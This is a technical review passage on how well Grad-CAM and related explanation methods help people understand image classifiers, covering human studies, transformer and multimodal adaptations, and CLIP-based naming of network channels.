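If someone understands how a network decides, they should be able to predict its answers on new pictures. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) based a test on this idea in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and recruited 1,150 crowd workers. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, shown without heatmaps so that people couldn't read the answers off them. They repeated this twice with more examples.

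Each of the three tasks used a different network. The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second identified two families of leaves that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third often confused two species of fox. Each task had about 30 people per group. The table gives each group's average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | Ratio |
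|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful of six heatmap methods on the task with huskies and wolves. On the leaf task, three methods based on pixel gradients were significantly better than no explanation, but Grad-CAM was not. No method helped on the fox task. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas without using the network. On the husky and fox tasks, this group did slightly worse than people with no explanation, so Grad-CAM's gain on the husky task did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

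Colin and colleagues attribute the differences to what a person needs to know in each task. When the network relies on snow, a person only needs to see that the bright area lies outside the animal, but when it compares two foxes, a person needs more than a bright patch on the ear in both pictures. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked and found that heatmaps helped less as similarity increased.

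Three tasks are too few to rule out other causes, such as differences between the networks. But the explanation also fits Nguyen and colleagues' results for dogs, where the heatmaps often marked a large part of the body without singling out a feature that distinguished the breeds. It is also a practical reason to add named concepts to a heatmap.

Lack of faithfulness does not seem to explain the failures. Colin and colleagues compared each method's deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, with its usefulness to people and found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. A more faithful heatmap can be harder to read, or can mark the right place without showing what rule the model follows. Faithfulness still matters, because people can learn a clear but false rule from an unfaithful map.

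*I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) uses the labels a person gives to pictures to estimate which visual concepts they rely on. It then selects training pictures, with their heatmaps, that should correct that person's misunderstandings. In the researchers' own study with 100 people, participants predicted the network's answers better with *I-CEE* than with a method that ignored individual differences when selecting examples. Both methods paired examples with explanations, so the result is evidence for tailoring the examples to the person rather than for heatmaps in general.

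### Finding unknown shortcuts

The husky task suits heatmaps because the shortcut is visible and covers a large area. In practice, someone checking a network may not know what to look for. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained some networks that relied on a text tag, stripes or a blurred background, and others that ignored these signals.

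The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. They tested explanations from SmoothGrad (pixel gradients averaged over noisy copies of the picture), TCAV, and a method that ranks training pictures by their influence on the prediction, but did not test Grad-CAM. The table gives the median ratings for networks that used a shortcut.

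| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty networks but did not lead them to reject them. With a warning, only people who had TCAV scores rejected the networks. TCAV tests only concepts that the user supplies, so it helped people confirm a suspicion they already had. The team that reported this limitation included Been Kim, who had led the original work on TCAV.

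In measurements without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps based on pixel gradients could mark a visible tag when the network used it, but often also marked the tag when the network ignored it. The heatmaps also did not reliably reveal reliance on a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may effectively detect unknown shortcuts. Its evidence is computed scores, so it does not show whether a person looking at the explanations would notice the shortcut.

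Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image classifier in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. A smiley-face patch, for instance, made the network classify 95.8% of pictures as "bullfrog", and a fork in the scene could make it classify a picture as "cicada". They compared maps from 16 methods with the positions of the planted patches. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, even though every test picture contained the patch.

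This comparison did not involve people. Someone might notice a suspicious patch even if the map covered only part of it, so the scores may understate how useful the maps would be. The study's participants used a different kind of tool, which generates pictures that provoke the faulty answer. Such tools have an important advantage, because a heatmap can reveal a planted fault only if the user already has a picture that triggers it. Casper and colleagues add that someone with such pictures could often find the fault by looking at the network's answers to them.

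### How people judge whether a heatmap fits

How people see a heatmap also affects how they use it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps matched an outlined object. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine displays of the same map with different settings and selected all those that seemed to capture the object. The researchers chose maps that fitted imperfectly to make the judgement difficult.

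On average, people accepted 3.59 of the nine displays when the map spread beyond the object, but only 2.41 when it covered too little of the object. When the map was too large, they accepted more colour and contour-line displays than plain masks, probably because they treated the dim areas as unimportant. This tolerance matters for Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps often extend past the object. The study measured whether a map appears to fit an object, so it cannot show how well people work out what the network used.

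Several studies from 2025 and 2026 also focus on how heatmaps look to people. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the relevant parts of paintings and then ranked maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries tried to identify the class from a heatmap. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether pixel-gradient maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. All three therefore measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

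Trust is a particularly weak measure. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that, in several studies by its Oregon State team, simple heatmaps increased people's trust in a network without improving their predictions of its answers, and sometimes made those predictions worse. Participants in the studies by Kim and colleagues also valued explanations highly. On average, they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones.

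### Radiologists and the case for a quick check

Defenders of heatmaps can fairly object that many of these studies expect too much. Grad-CAM adds little computation, so a specialist can look through hundreds of maps for ones that highlight an unexpected region, then investigate further with other methods, instead of accepting or rejecting an answer based on one map. Each map then only has to raise a reasonable suspicion. The husky task supports this argument, since people with no special training learned from a few heatmaps that the network relied on the background.

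Medical images are a demanding test of the argument because the evidence can be small. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared how well seven heatmap methods and radiologists located ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM did best among the methods, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and its maps were more accurate when the network was more confident. An expert would therefore get the least reliable maps in some of the cases where a second opinion would help most.

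The comparison measured how well the heatmaps agreed with experts, although the purpose of checking a heatmap is to notice disagreement. But a radiologist cannot tell from the heatmap alone whether an odd bright area comes from a fault in the network or an error in the heatmap. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the researchers concluded heatmaps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

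*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), which introduces a system for detecting lung cancer, reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. However, the system's developers ran the test, and because the radiologists always read the images without heatmaps first, seeing the same scans again could by itself have made them faster and more accurate. A group that read the scans twice without heatmaps would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

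Other clinical studies measure only whether the maps look sensible. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a lung disease classifier, and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 came from correctly classified X-rays, so the review does not show whether the maps would have helped anyone notice a mistake.

Expertise in machine learning did not clearly make heatmaps more useful either. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet task with 11 researchers in the field. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used the nearest training pictures were right 76.7%. The groups were too small for a firm conclusion, and defenders of heatmaps recommend them for tasks other than judging single answers.

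Heatmaps are a reasonable quick check when a shortcut is visible and lies away from the object. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using a picture that contains the suspected shortcut and computing the map for the class associated with that shortcut. A strange map is a reason to edit the picture and see whether the network's answer changes, but a sensible map is much weaker evidence that the network is sound, as the COVID-19 classifier shows.

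### Whether added structure helps

The largest reported gain from a structured explanation comes from the Oregon State team's test of its own structured attention graphs. The team chose pictures that the network could recognise from several different sets of regions, hid parts of them and asked people to predict the network's response. Accuracy rose from 57% to 86% with the graphs. Grad-CAM and I-GOS heatmaps made no significant difference, and scores with either were slightly lower than with no explanation.

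The task suited the graphs unusually well because participants could look up a similar case among the confidences in the graph, while heatmaps don't show confidences. The result shows that people can use a graph to answer questions about combinations of regions, but not that they would predict the network's answers better on new pictures.

How the graph was presented also made a large difference. With an earlier version, people took 140% longer than those with no explanation and did not answer significantly better. They spent much of that time comparing the hidden patches in the question with those in the graph. After the researchers added interactive arrows that pointed to similar cases, accuracy rose from 66% to 86% and response times fell by 30%, although people still needed about 70% longer than with heatmaps.

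The same team also tested the compressed features from its small extra network. When people had to distinguish five similar kinds of seagull, visualizations of these features raised their accuracy from 56% to 72%. The visualizations did not help with four categories of breast cancer cells, because people quickly learned to classify the cells almost as well as the network did, leaving little room for improvement. Both tests measured whether people could classify the pictures, not whether they understood the network.

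CRAFT's developers, who included Colin and Fel, tested its concepts on the three prediction tasks that Colin and colleagues had used for heatmaps. They reported a significant improvement on two, though they were testing their own method. These tasks test understanding better than the seagull task does, because participants had to predict the network's answers, including its mistakes.

Kim and colleagues independently compared Grad-CAM with two networks that explain their answers by matching parts of a photograph to prototypes, which are patches from training pictures. ProtoPNet presents a list of matches, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. When the network was right and people had to choose the correct prediction from four options, they scored 71.2% with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. The ProtoPNet studies also took about twice as long as those with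 Grad-CAM. In the task with single predictions, however, people believed fewer of the wrong answers with ProtoPNet (53.6%) than with Grad-CAM (67.2%).

Part of the difficulty was that people and networks rated the similarity of patches differently. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.06. A reader who sees no resemblance between two patches cannot follow an explanation that depends on it, even if the tree sets out the steps clearly.

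The comparison does not isolate the effect of structure, because the explanations came from different networks and Kim and colleagues had simplified the prototype explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the researchers grouped the prototypes by class and hid the activation values, so participants did not see the process the network used. Kim and colleagues had reason to simplify, since ProtoTree's full tree has 511 decision nodes and overwhelmed people in early trials.

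The Oregon State team suggests testing people on several networks with different levels of accuracy, to separate understanding a network from recognising objects. Someone who always predicts that the network will give the correct label would do well with an accurate network but badly with an inaccurate one. To do well with both, people would have to use the explanations to learn when each network makes mistakes.

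## Grad-CAM on vision transformers and multimodal models, 2021 to 2026

Grad-CAM's formula needs feature maps. Most of the networks in the tests with people were convolutional and had them, but the vision transformer, introduced in late 2020, does not have them. It is now a standard image classifier and a common component of models that combine images with text. Researchers still run Grad-CAM on it, but the heatmap depends on choices that do not arise in a convolutional network.

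### From patches to tokens

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a widely used version, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid and uses 768 numbers, or embedding dimensions, per token. The model adds information about each patch's position and an extra class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks of the same design.

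In each block, attention mixes information between the tokens. The model computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. With these as the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ numbers in each key, the result is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Row $i$ of $A$ contains the attention weights for averaging all the tokens' values into token $i$'s output, and these weights add up to 1. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different learned parameters. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately. After the last block, the standard classifier computes the class scores from the class token alone.

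An activation in a convolutional layer depends on a limited area around its position, but a token in a vision transformer can contain information from anywhere in the image after a single block. The token's grid position therefore shows which patch it started from, but not where its current content came from.

### The usual adaptation

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, describe how programs usually adapt the method. The program chooses a block and one of the outputs inside it, which forms a matrix $F$ with a row for each token and a column for each embedding dimension. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to $F$, drops the class token's row and averages the gradients over the $n$ patch tokens. The average for each dimension then serves as that dimension's weight:

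$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad L^c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k F_{ik} \right)$$

Finally, the program arranges the $n$ values in the original 14 by 14 grid and enlarges it. The method uses embedding dimensions in place of channels and patches in place of positions.

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so only channels with positive weights can brighten a convolutional heatmap. Token values in a transformer can be negative, so a dimension with a negative weight also brightens the map wherever its value is negative. A text that listed only the dimensions with the highest weights, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with channels, would leave out these negatively weighted dimensions.

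Averaging also fails near the end of the model. Once the class token has collected its information in the last block, the patch tokens can no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Some programs avoid this by using the class token's gradient as the weights. A patch is then bright if its vector resembles one that would raise the score in the class token's place, even though the patch's own vector no longer affects the score.

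### One block, four maps

A small example shows how much the choice of output matters. Suppose the last block has one head and the image has four patches. Each patch has some evidence for "tiger cat", the class token receives a share of it, and the class score is the sum of the evidence the token receives. The first three rows of the table describe the model, and the rest are possible heatmaps before rescaling.

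| | Cat, top left | Cat, top right | Grass, bottom left | Wall, bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the class token | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Evidence offered | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score of 1.8 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Map from the normalised tokens entering the block | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map from attention, with an average gradient | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
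| Map from attention, each entry with its own gradient | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Map from later outputs, with an average gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map from the normalised tokens gives both cats the same brightness, although the class token took five times as much from the first. The calculation holds the attention fixed while the tokens vary. Averaging the gradients replaces each patch's share with the mean share of 0.25, much as it removes differences between positions in VGG-16. The first attention map, by contrast, shows where the class token collected information, so the grass is the second-brightest patch even though it lowered the score.

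Multiplying each attention value by its own gradient gives the right contributions here, except that the ReLU removes the negative one. Several methods that Wall and colleagues examined work this way. In a full model, however, the tokens entering the last block already contain information from other patches, so a token's exact contribution may differ from that of the image patch at the same position.

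Wall and colleagues also compared these options on a real photograph of a terrier, which ViT-B/16 labelled correctly. They produced 13 maps for each of the 12 blocks, 156 in total, by combining six outputs per block with two kinds of weights and adding the raw attention. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. The middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last block. One photograph is not enough to determine which map is most faithful, but the comparison shows how easily someone could choose the map that looks best.

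### Attention weighted by gradients

Attention rollout, an older way to explain transformers, multiplies the attention matrices of successive blocks to trace information back to the patches. It uses no class score, so it gives the same map for "cat" and "dog". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) made the tracing depend on the class.

Their method first passes relevance backwards from the chosen class, as layer-wise relevance propagation does. They had to change the rules, because the older ones assume a ReLU and do not preserve the total relevance when a layer multiplies two sets of activations together, as attention does. For each block $b$, the method then combines the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention values with their gradients:

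$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\left( \nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)} \right)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, the plus sign keeps only the positive products, and the mean is over heads. The identity matrix $I$ is included because each block adds its result to its input, so every token keeps some of its own content. The class token's row of $C$ becomes the heatmap.

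This avoids the average over patches and uses every block instead of one. It also discards negative evidence in every block, so it cannot show that the grass counted against "tiger cat". Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over existing methods in segmentation tests and in tests that remove parts of the input. For comparison, they applied Grad-CAM to the class token's attention in the last layer, which they described as the best way they had found. Wall and colleagues object that this is only one of many possible versions of Grad-CAM, so beating it is weak evidence of an advantage over the others.

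### The audit of 175 papers

The terrier experiment would matter less if researchers stated which version they used. For an audit published in August 2026, Wall and colleagues searched for papers since 2021 that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They screened more than 550 from major computer vision venues, the NeurIPS conference and the journal IEEE Access, and read the 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer. The table shows how these papers supported their use of the method.

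| Support given | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only work on convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or a transformer version the paper says it used | 26 | 15% |
| A transformer version, without saying whether the paper used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| No source | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described their own version and 13 adopted someone else's. Eight of those adopters used the version from ALBEF, a 2021 model for images and text. Even the original descriptions had gaps. For example, a lung nodule classifier gives each patch one weight by averaging over the embedding dimensions. Its published formula then sums the weighted patch vectors, which would leave one number per dimension and none per patch. The paper doesn't explain how this became a heatmap or which layer the vectors came from.

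The audit measures how well papers report their method, not whether their heatmaps are faithful to the model, and a precisely described map can still be wrong. Some authors may have used well-defined code that they did not describe, but a reader who has only the paper cannot tell. In 135 of the 175 papers, the heatmap was just an illustration. Another 23 used it in a further step, such as masking patches or outlining objects, where an undocumented choice could change the results as well as the heatmap.

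### Larger models do not give better maps

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026), Cedro and Chlebus tested whether larger models, which often classify more accurately, also produce better heatmaps. They compared 11 models with 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters. They trained four sizes of ResNet and three of DenseNet from scratch, and fine-tuned four pretrained models, including ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. The models performed two-way classification of pet photographs and of chest X-rays for COVID-19 or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). People had outlined the animal or the signs of disease in the images.

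The researchers trained each model three times with different random seeds and made five kinds of heatmap, including Grad-CAM, for 200 test images per seed. For the first measure, they selected the brightest pixels, as many as the outline contains, and calculated the fraction that fell inside it. For the second, they checked whether positive values lay inside the outline and negative values outside.

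The researchers ran 90 statistical tests of model size, one for each combination of three model families, three image collections, five heatmap methods and two measures. Size made no significant difference in 48 tests. The largest model came first in 11 of the other 42, and most differences were negligible or small. The researchers report the 11 wins as 12% of all tests, which makes large models look worse than they are because it includes the tests that found no difference. Without those tests, the share is 26%. Each family has two to four models, so the largest would win between a quarter and half of the time by chance. The results therefore give no reason to expect better maps from a larger model, but they are weak evidence that small models are better.

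The transformers' Grad-CAM scores need a closer look. Randomly chosen pixels would score about the same as the outline's share of the image.

| Images | Share of image outlined | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 18.1% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| Pets | 29.7% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 41.1% |
| Pneumothorax | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

On the first two collections, both transformers classified almost perfectly, yet their heatmaps were barely better than chance. The choice of layer may be responsible. Cedro and Chlebus took the tokens from a normalisation step in the last block. This step appears to come after attention, where the patch gradients are zero if the classifier reads only the class token. Zero gradients would leave the maps nearly blank, which would explain why shuffling the image's pixels hardly changed them. But randomising the model's weights did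 change them, so the explanation is uncertain. If it is right, the comparison between the two transformers shows little about how model size affects Grad-CAM, although the study's overall finding rests mostly on other models and methods.

The low pneumothorax scores are also hard to interpret because the average pneumothorax outline is smaller than one cell of a ResNet's last grid, as are the pituitary tumours in the SVD-Fusion CAM tests.

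### Maps for single words

A classifier has a fixed list of classes to explain, but explaining a model that handles text requires a different target. Some models use cross-attention to score how well a sentence matches a picture. The queries come from words and the keys and values from image patches, so the attention matrix has a row for each word and a column for each patch. Weighting the row for "dog" by the gradient of the matching score gives a map for that word. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) extends the work by Chefer and colleagues to models of this general kind.

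Wall and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for individual words in BLIP, a model for images and text, using the caption "A dog on a white bed". The maps varied with both the word and the transformer block, and those for ordinary words almost vanished in late blocks. ALBEF's version averages over all the words, so it gives one map for the whole sentence and doesn't show which word a region supports.

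Models that write answers usually produce one token at a time, where a token is now a word or part of a word. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, make a separate map for each. The model's last layer has a vector of weights $w_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, which it uses to score that token as the next one. The method applies those weights to the final vector $f_i$ at each image position:

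$$A_{t,i} = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_i^\top w_t)$$

This method resembles CAM and needs no gradient. In CAM, the class score is the average of the map, but here the model scores the next token from the vector at the current text position. The map shows which image positions have vectors that match the word, but a match does not prove that the model used that position to choose it.

Li and colleagues noticed that earlier words in an answer interfere with the maps for later ones. In one example, the map for "fork" also marked the plate, which the answer had already mentioned. Their method averages the maps of all earlier tokens, giving more weight to those related to the current word. It then multiplies this average, $E$, by the factor $s$ that best fits it to the current map, and subtracts $sE$ from that map. If the map for "fork" is (4, 6, 2) over the plate, fork and table, and $E$ is (4, 0, 2), the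 best fit is $s = 1$ and the result is (0, 6, 0). A filter then removes isolated bright spots.

The researchers call the subtraction estimated causal inference, but it changes nothing in the model or its input. If the model recognised a blurry fork partly because it lay beside a plate, the subtraction would remove real evidence from the map. The evaluation could not detect this, because maps score well if they cover the named object and stay dark for words like "the". The researchers report improvements of 5.45% to 11.0% on this measure across seven models. They measured plausibility because altering the image can change the generated text, so the word under study may no longer appear. A test could avoid this problem by keeping the original answer fixed and recording how the probability of "fork" changes when the fork is covered.

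### Diffusion-CAM

Some newer multimodal models do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and fills in its tokens over several steps, working on the whole answer in parallel. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-CAM*, adapted Grad-CAM to these models. The target is the sum of the final scores of selected answer tokens, so it can stand for a single word or a phrase:

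$$y = \sum_{t \in T} z_t$$

The program takes the gradient of this sum with respect to the image tokens in a middle layer. It can only do this at a step where the model's internal sequence still includes all the image tokens. In LaViDa, the model used in the paper, that is the first step. The program then averages the gradients, weights the embedding dimensions and applies a ReLU, as in standard Grad-CAM.

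Four clean-up stages then filter out isolated spots, smooth the weaker areas, dim the background, and subtract outliers and patterns linked to repeated words such as "the". On photographs from COCO, the average overlap with the outlined objects was 19.93% for Grad-CAM and 30.10% for Diffusion-CAM. Without the clean-up, Diffusion-CAM scored 20.12%, so nearly all of the gain comes from editing the finished map. The dimming stage cuts weak values by up to half, whether or not the model relied on those areas.

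Zuo and colleagues promise faithful explanations in the paper's subtitle, but their measures all compare maps with outlined objects. They did not cover the highlighted regions to see whether the answer changed. Overlap also depended heavily on the layer, falling from 30.10% at layer 10 to 19.08% at layer 29.

### Structured explanations built on an unspecified map

A program that describes every patch whose value is at least half of the map's maximum would give three different descriptions of the four-patch example. It would report two cats if the map came from the normalised tokens, a cat and some grass if it came from attention weighted by an average gradient, and only the cat on the left if each attention value was weighted by its own gradient. Each description fits its map, and all three come from the same model, image and class. A reader who knows only that the program used Grad-CAM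 cannot reproduce any of the descriptions or work out why they differ.

Checking the description against the model is no easier. If covering the second cat barely changes the score, either the naming step or the map could be wrong, and nobody can tell which without the details of the map. Methods that factor the activations avoid the heatmap, but researchers still need to state which block and output they used. These methods may also need a different factorisation, because the non-negative factorisation in ICE and CRAFT does not suit token vectors with negative values.

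Wall and colleagues recommend that authors report which block and output they used, how they treated the class token, how they combined gradients and heads, and how they rebuilt the grid. They also recommend stating the exact target. For instance, one method for CLIP takes the gradient after the softmax, so a region can brighten because it lowers the score of a rival class. For a model that writes text, authors should also report the prompt and the answer up to the word being explained, since the map for "fork" may depend on whether the model has already mentioned the plate.

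## Names supplied by vision-language models, 2022 to 2026

Network Dissection could name a channel only after people had outlined thousands of objects, and CRAFT's users had to name each factor by looking at examples. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made both kinds of work avoidable. It was trained on pairs of images and captions, and it turns any picture or phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. A picture's embedding lies close to the embeddings of phrases that describe it, so a program can score any picture against any word without labelled examples.

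The main objection to naming channels with CLIP is that the names may reflect this second model's associations and the chosen word list more than the classifier. For example, if a channel responds to gravel and the list contains "beach" but not "gravel", CLIP may well name the channel "beach".

### Describing a channel with CLIP

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes a network, a set of unlabelled probe images and a list of candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every image against every word. The program runs the network on the same images and records each channel's average activation for each image. It then labels each channel with the word whose CLIP scores best fit those activations.

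Comparing the two lists of numbers directly works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the channel. Oikarinen and Weng use this score for word $t$ and channel $k$ instead:

$$\sum_x \log\bigl(1 + m_k(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \log \bar{p}(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the word $t$ for image $x$, out of all the words in the list. $m_k(x)$ falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the channel most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The first term is therefore high only if the word fits nearly all of the top 100 images. The second term subtracts how well the word fits the top images of the layer's channels in general, so that a word like "photo" is not chosen for every channel.

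Naming all the channels in five layers of a ResNet-50 took less than four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection. The researchers judged the descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen channels.

In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to name the units of the network's output layer, where the correct name is the class name. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the word list, it named 95.0% of the units correctly. Output units are the easiest case, because training makes each one respond to a named class. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that a single word cannot describe every channel inside the network. The method also ignores where in the image a channel responds, which makes simple patterns harder to name.

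### What the word list and CLIP contribute

The 95.0% depends on having the right answers in the list. On a scale of closeness in meaning to the class name, where 1 means the same, the names averaged 0.42 when the list held 3,000 common English words, 0.53 when it held 20,000, and 0.97 when it held the class names. The network was the same each time, so these differences come entirely from the list.

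Accuracy also depends on the probe images. With the class names as the list, it fell from 95.0% on ImageNet photographs to 46.2% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures that includes no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified the unit for "little blue heron" from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

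That result is impressive, but it shows how much the method relies on CLIP. The name was correct because CLIP and the classifier both rated the same pictures as slightly heron-like. If a classifier has learned an odd shortcut that CLIP does not share, such as a printing mark on certain photographs, CLIP may have no suitable word for it, but the program will still return the best match on the list.

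Channels with a high weight for a class tended to have names similar to the class name, which suggests that the names reflect the classifier, since CLIP has no access to its weights. The correlation between weight and similarity was 0.12 over all two million weights of the last layer and 0.26 over the 50,000 highest. Both correlations are weak, but names unrelated to the network's computation would not produce them.

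### Scoring a name with generated pictures

*CLIP-Dissect* could check names objectively only in the output layer. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) extended the check to any channel by generating pictures of the named thing. For a channel named "submarine", an image generator produces 50 pictures of submarines, and the program compares the channel's activations on them with those on ordinary control photographs. The main score is the share of all generated-control pairs in which the generated picture activates the channel more. A perfect score is 1, and a name unrelated to the channel should score about 0.5.

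On output units of a ResNet-18, the true class names scored 0.98 on average and randomly chosen names scored 0.47. Kopf and colleagues then scored three naming methods on several networks, using 50 channels near the end of each. INVERT chooses the label that best separates images with high activations from those with low activations, so it needs labelled images but not CLIP. MILAN uses a caption generator trained on human descriptions of channels.

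| Network | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

CLIP-Dissect's names are clearly better than chance, and on the two convolutional networks they match names from labelled images. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses names by nearly the same measure used here to score them. MILAN's low scores may partly reflect vague descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard to turn into a picture. All the methods did worse in earlier layers.

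This answers part of the objection, because the score depends on the classifier's own response to the named thing. If CLIP associates a word with the top images but the channel doesn't respond to what the word names, the score would be close to 0.5. But a name can score well even if it is too specific. A channel that responds to every dog would give "beagle" a high score, since pictures of beagles activate it more than most control photographs do. The image generator also learned from captioned pictures, so it may share some of CLIP's associations and put, say, a beach behind every surfboard. Even an accurate name doesn't show that the channel influenced a particular decision.

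### TextCAM

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the classifier's decision by combining CLIP with Grad-CAM's channel weights. It outputs a heatmap with about five words describing the evidence behind it. It can also use weights from other CAM variants, but Zhao and colleagues found Grad-CAM's the most stable.

The program first finds a direction in CLIP's embedding space for each channel. It ranks a set of reference images by the channel's average activation and takes the 100 highest and the 100 lowest. CLIP turns these 200 images into embeddings, and linear discriminant analysis finds the direction $p_j$ along which the two groups' averages are farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. If channel $j$ responds to stripes, $p_j$ should point from plain things towards striped ones.

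To explain one image, the program multiplies each direction by the channel's average activation $a_j$ in that image and by its Grad-CAM weight for the chosen class, then adds up the results:

$$T = \sum_j \alpha^c_j \, a_j \, p_j$$

If the network averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, $\alpha^c_j a_j$ is proportional to the channel's exact contribution to the class score. TextCAM therefore avoids a weakness of the texts that Selvaraju and colleagues generated, which could include a concept from an inactive channel. In a network like VGG-16, errors from averaging the gradients still affect TextCAM.

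The last step turns $T$ into words. ChatGPT wrote the general word list, which covers colours, textures, shapes, abstract concepts, and entities such as animals and objects. With the CLIP embeddings $e_i$ of these words as the columns of a matrix $E$, the program looks for non-negative word weights $\omega$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|T - E\omega\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \omega_i + \beta \sum_{i \ne j} \omega_i \omega_j \, e_i^\top e_j$$

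The first term rewards a close fit, the second keeps the number of words small, and the third discourages choosing several words with nearly the same meaning.

In the tiger cat example, the three channels contributed 4 from stripes, 2 from the ear and −2 from grass. If their directions are perpendicular and exactly match the words "striped", "pointed ears" and "grass", the best word weights are 3, 1 and 0 with $\lambda = 1$, and only "striped" remains with $\lambda = 2$. Grass never appears because the word weights cannot be negative, so the text omits evidence against the class, just as Grad-CAM's ReLU does.

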